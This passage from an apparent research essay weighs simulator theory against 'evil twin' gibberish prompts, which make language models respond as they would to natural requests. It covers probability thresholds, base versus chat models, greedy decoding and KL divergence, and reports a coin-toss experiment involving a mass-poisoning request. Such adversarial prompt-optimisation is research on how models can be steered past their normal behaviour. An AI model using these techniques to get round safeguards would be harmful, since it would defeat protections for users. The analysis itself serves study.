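But "familiar" needs a definition that doesn't require the prompt to occur in the training text. As janus stresses, most prompts that lead to coherent text never occur there. The two invented prompts from the section on theory have log-probabilities of −40 for the natural one and −110 for the gibberish. In ten trillion tokens of text, the natural prompt has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of appearing and the gibberish about 1 in 10³⁵, so a model will almost certainly have encountered neither. It can handle the natural prompt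 because it has learned how familiar words combine.

Supporters of the theory could instead limit it by probability, deciding in advance that it covers only prompts with an average negative log-probability per token of up to, say, 7, which is between Cherepanova and Zou's averages for natural prompts and random tokens. An implausible response to a prompt within that limit would then count against the theory, while a response to a prompt above it would count neither way. Supporters would therefore have to give up some favourable evidence too, such as cases where a model treats gibberish above the limit as damaged English.

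*Heads or Tails* (2025) proposes a more formal standard, under which a language model simulates a system for an observer if the observer's causal model of that system is a correct simplified description of the language model itself. For example, an observer might model a person answering the soil request as taking in a topic and a number and producing that many suggestions on the topic. To qualify, the language model would need internal states that play the roles of topic and number, so that changing the state for the number changes how many suggestions it makes but not their subject. This standard could exclude accidental strings even when their outputs look right, but it only works if someone can describe the simulated system precisely enough.

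### Why base models are the fair test

Simulator theory began as a theory of base models. Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand models trained on human feedback. But much of the clearest evidence on evil twins comes from Vicuna and other chat models.

Chat formatting removes most of the problem that gibberish raises, because it marks the string as a user's message and indicates that a reply comes next. In the example with two sources, this might change the starting odds of a request from 1,000 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour. The same keywords would then raise the odds to 50,000 to 1 in favour. Further training has also taught the model to reply helpfully, so a good answer from a chat model is little evidence that it would have predicted one after the string alone.

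Chat models depart from pure prediction in other ways. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning, and the text stopped just before the result. The model continued with the side that led to the harmless problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of this text, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, as a predictor of coin tosses should.

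Marks and colleagues still think that simulation explains much of what chat models do. In their version, further training refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay from 2026, accepts this as roughly true but incomplete. It argues, for example, that a model needs machinery unrelated to characters to propose an answer, write "wait", try another and pick the better one. If a gibberish string affects such machinery, whether the string works reveals little about simulation.

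Base models avoid these complications, but tests on them can still be misleading, because many experiments always choose the most probable next token. Debris is hard to predict, so no single piece of it is very likely, and a fluent word can be the most probable next token even when debris is more likely overall. Suppose the model gives fluent text a probability of only 5%. Suppose also that "he" comes next 30% of the time in fluent text and 0.2% of the time in debris, where the most common token comes next 1% of the time. The total probability of "he" is then about 1.7%, compared with about 1% for the most common piece of debris. Once the model has written "he", the probability of fluent text rises to 89%, and a normal sentence is likely to follow.

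An ideal predictor could therefore write a fluent sentence after gibberish, even though it expected garbled text. This weakens the apparent conflict between simulator theory and the strings that Rakotonirina and colleagues found for Pythia, because those strings, too, only had to make each word of one continuation the most probable next word.

KL divergence can hide the same thing. Suppose a model given a twin responds as it would to the original request 1.2% of the time and writes debris otherwise. The divergence is then −log 0.012, which is about 4.4, as it was for the star twin. For Vicuna, GPT-4's grades rule this out in most cases, since 71 of the 100 twins got a faithful answer. But Melamed and colleagues reported no such grades for Pythia. On its 6.9-billion-parameter version, the twins had an average divergence of 19.7, which by the same calculation could mean a matching response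 about three times in a billion.

A fairer test would sample many continuations from a base model, without chat formatting or examples, and count how many are junk text, fluent text on other subjects, or suitable answers. The base models that solved about 40% of the garbled maths problems from Duan and colleagues had first received eight solved problems in plain English. Those examples were strong evidence that a solution would come next, however the models interpreted the gibberish, so the result does not settle the question.
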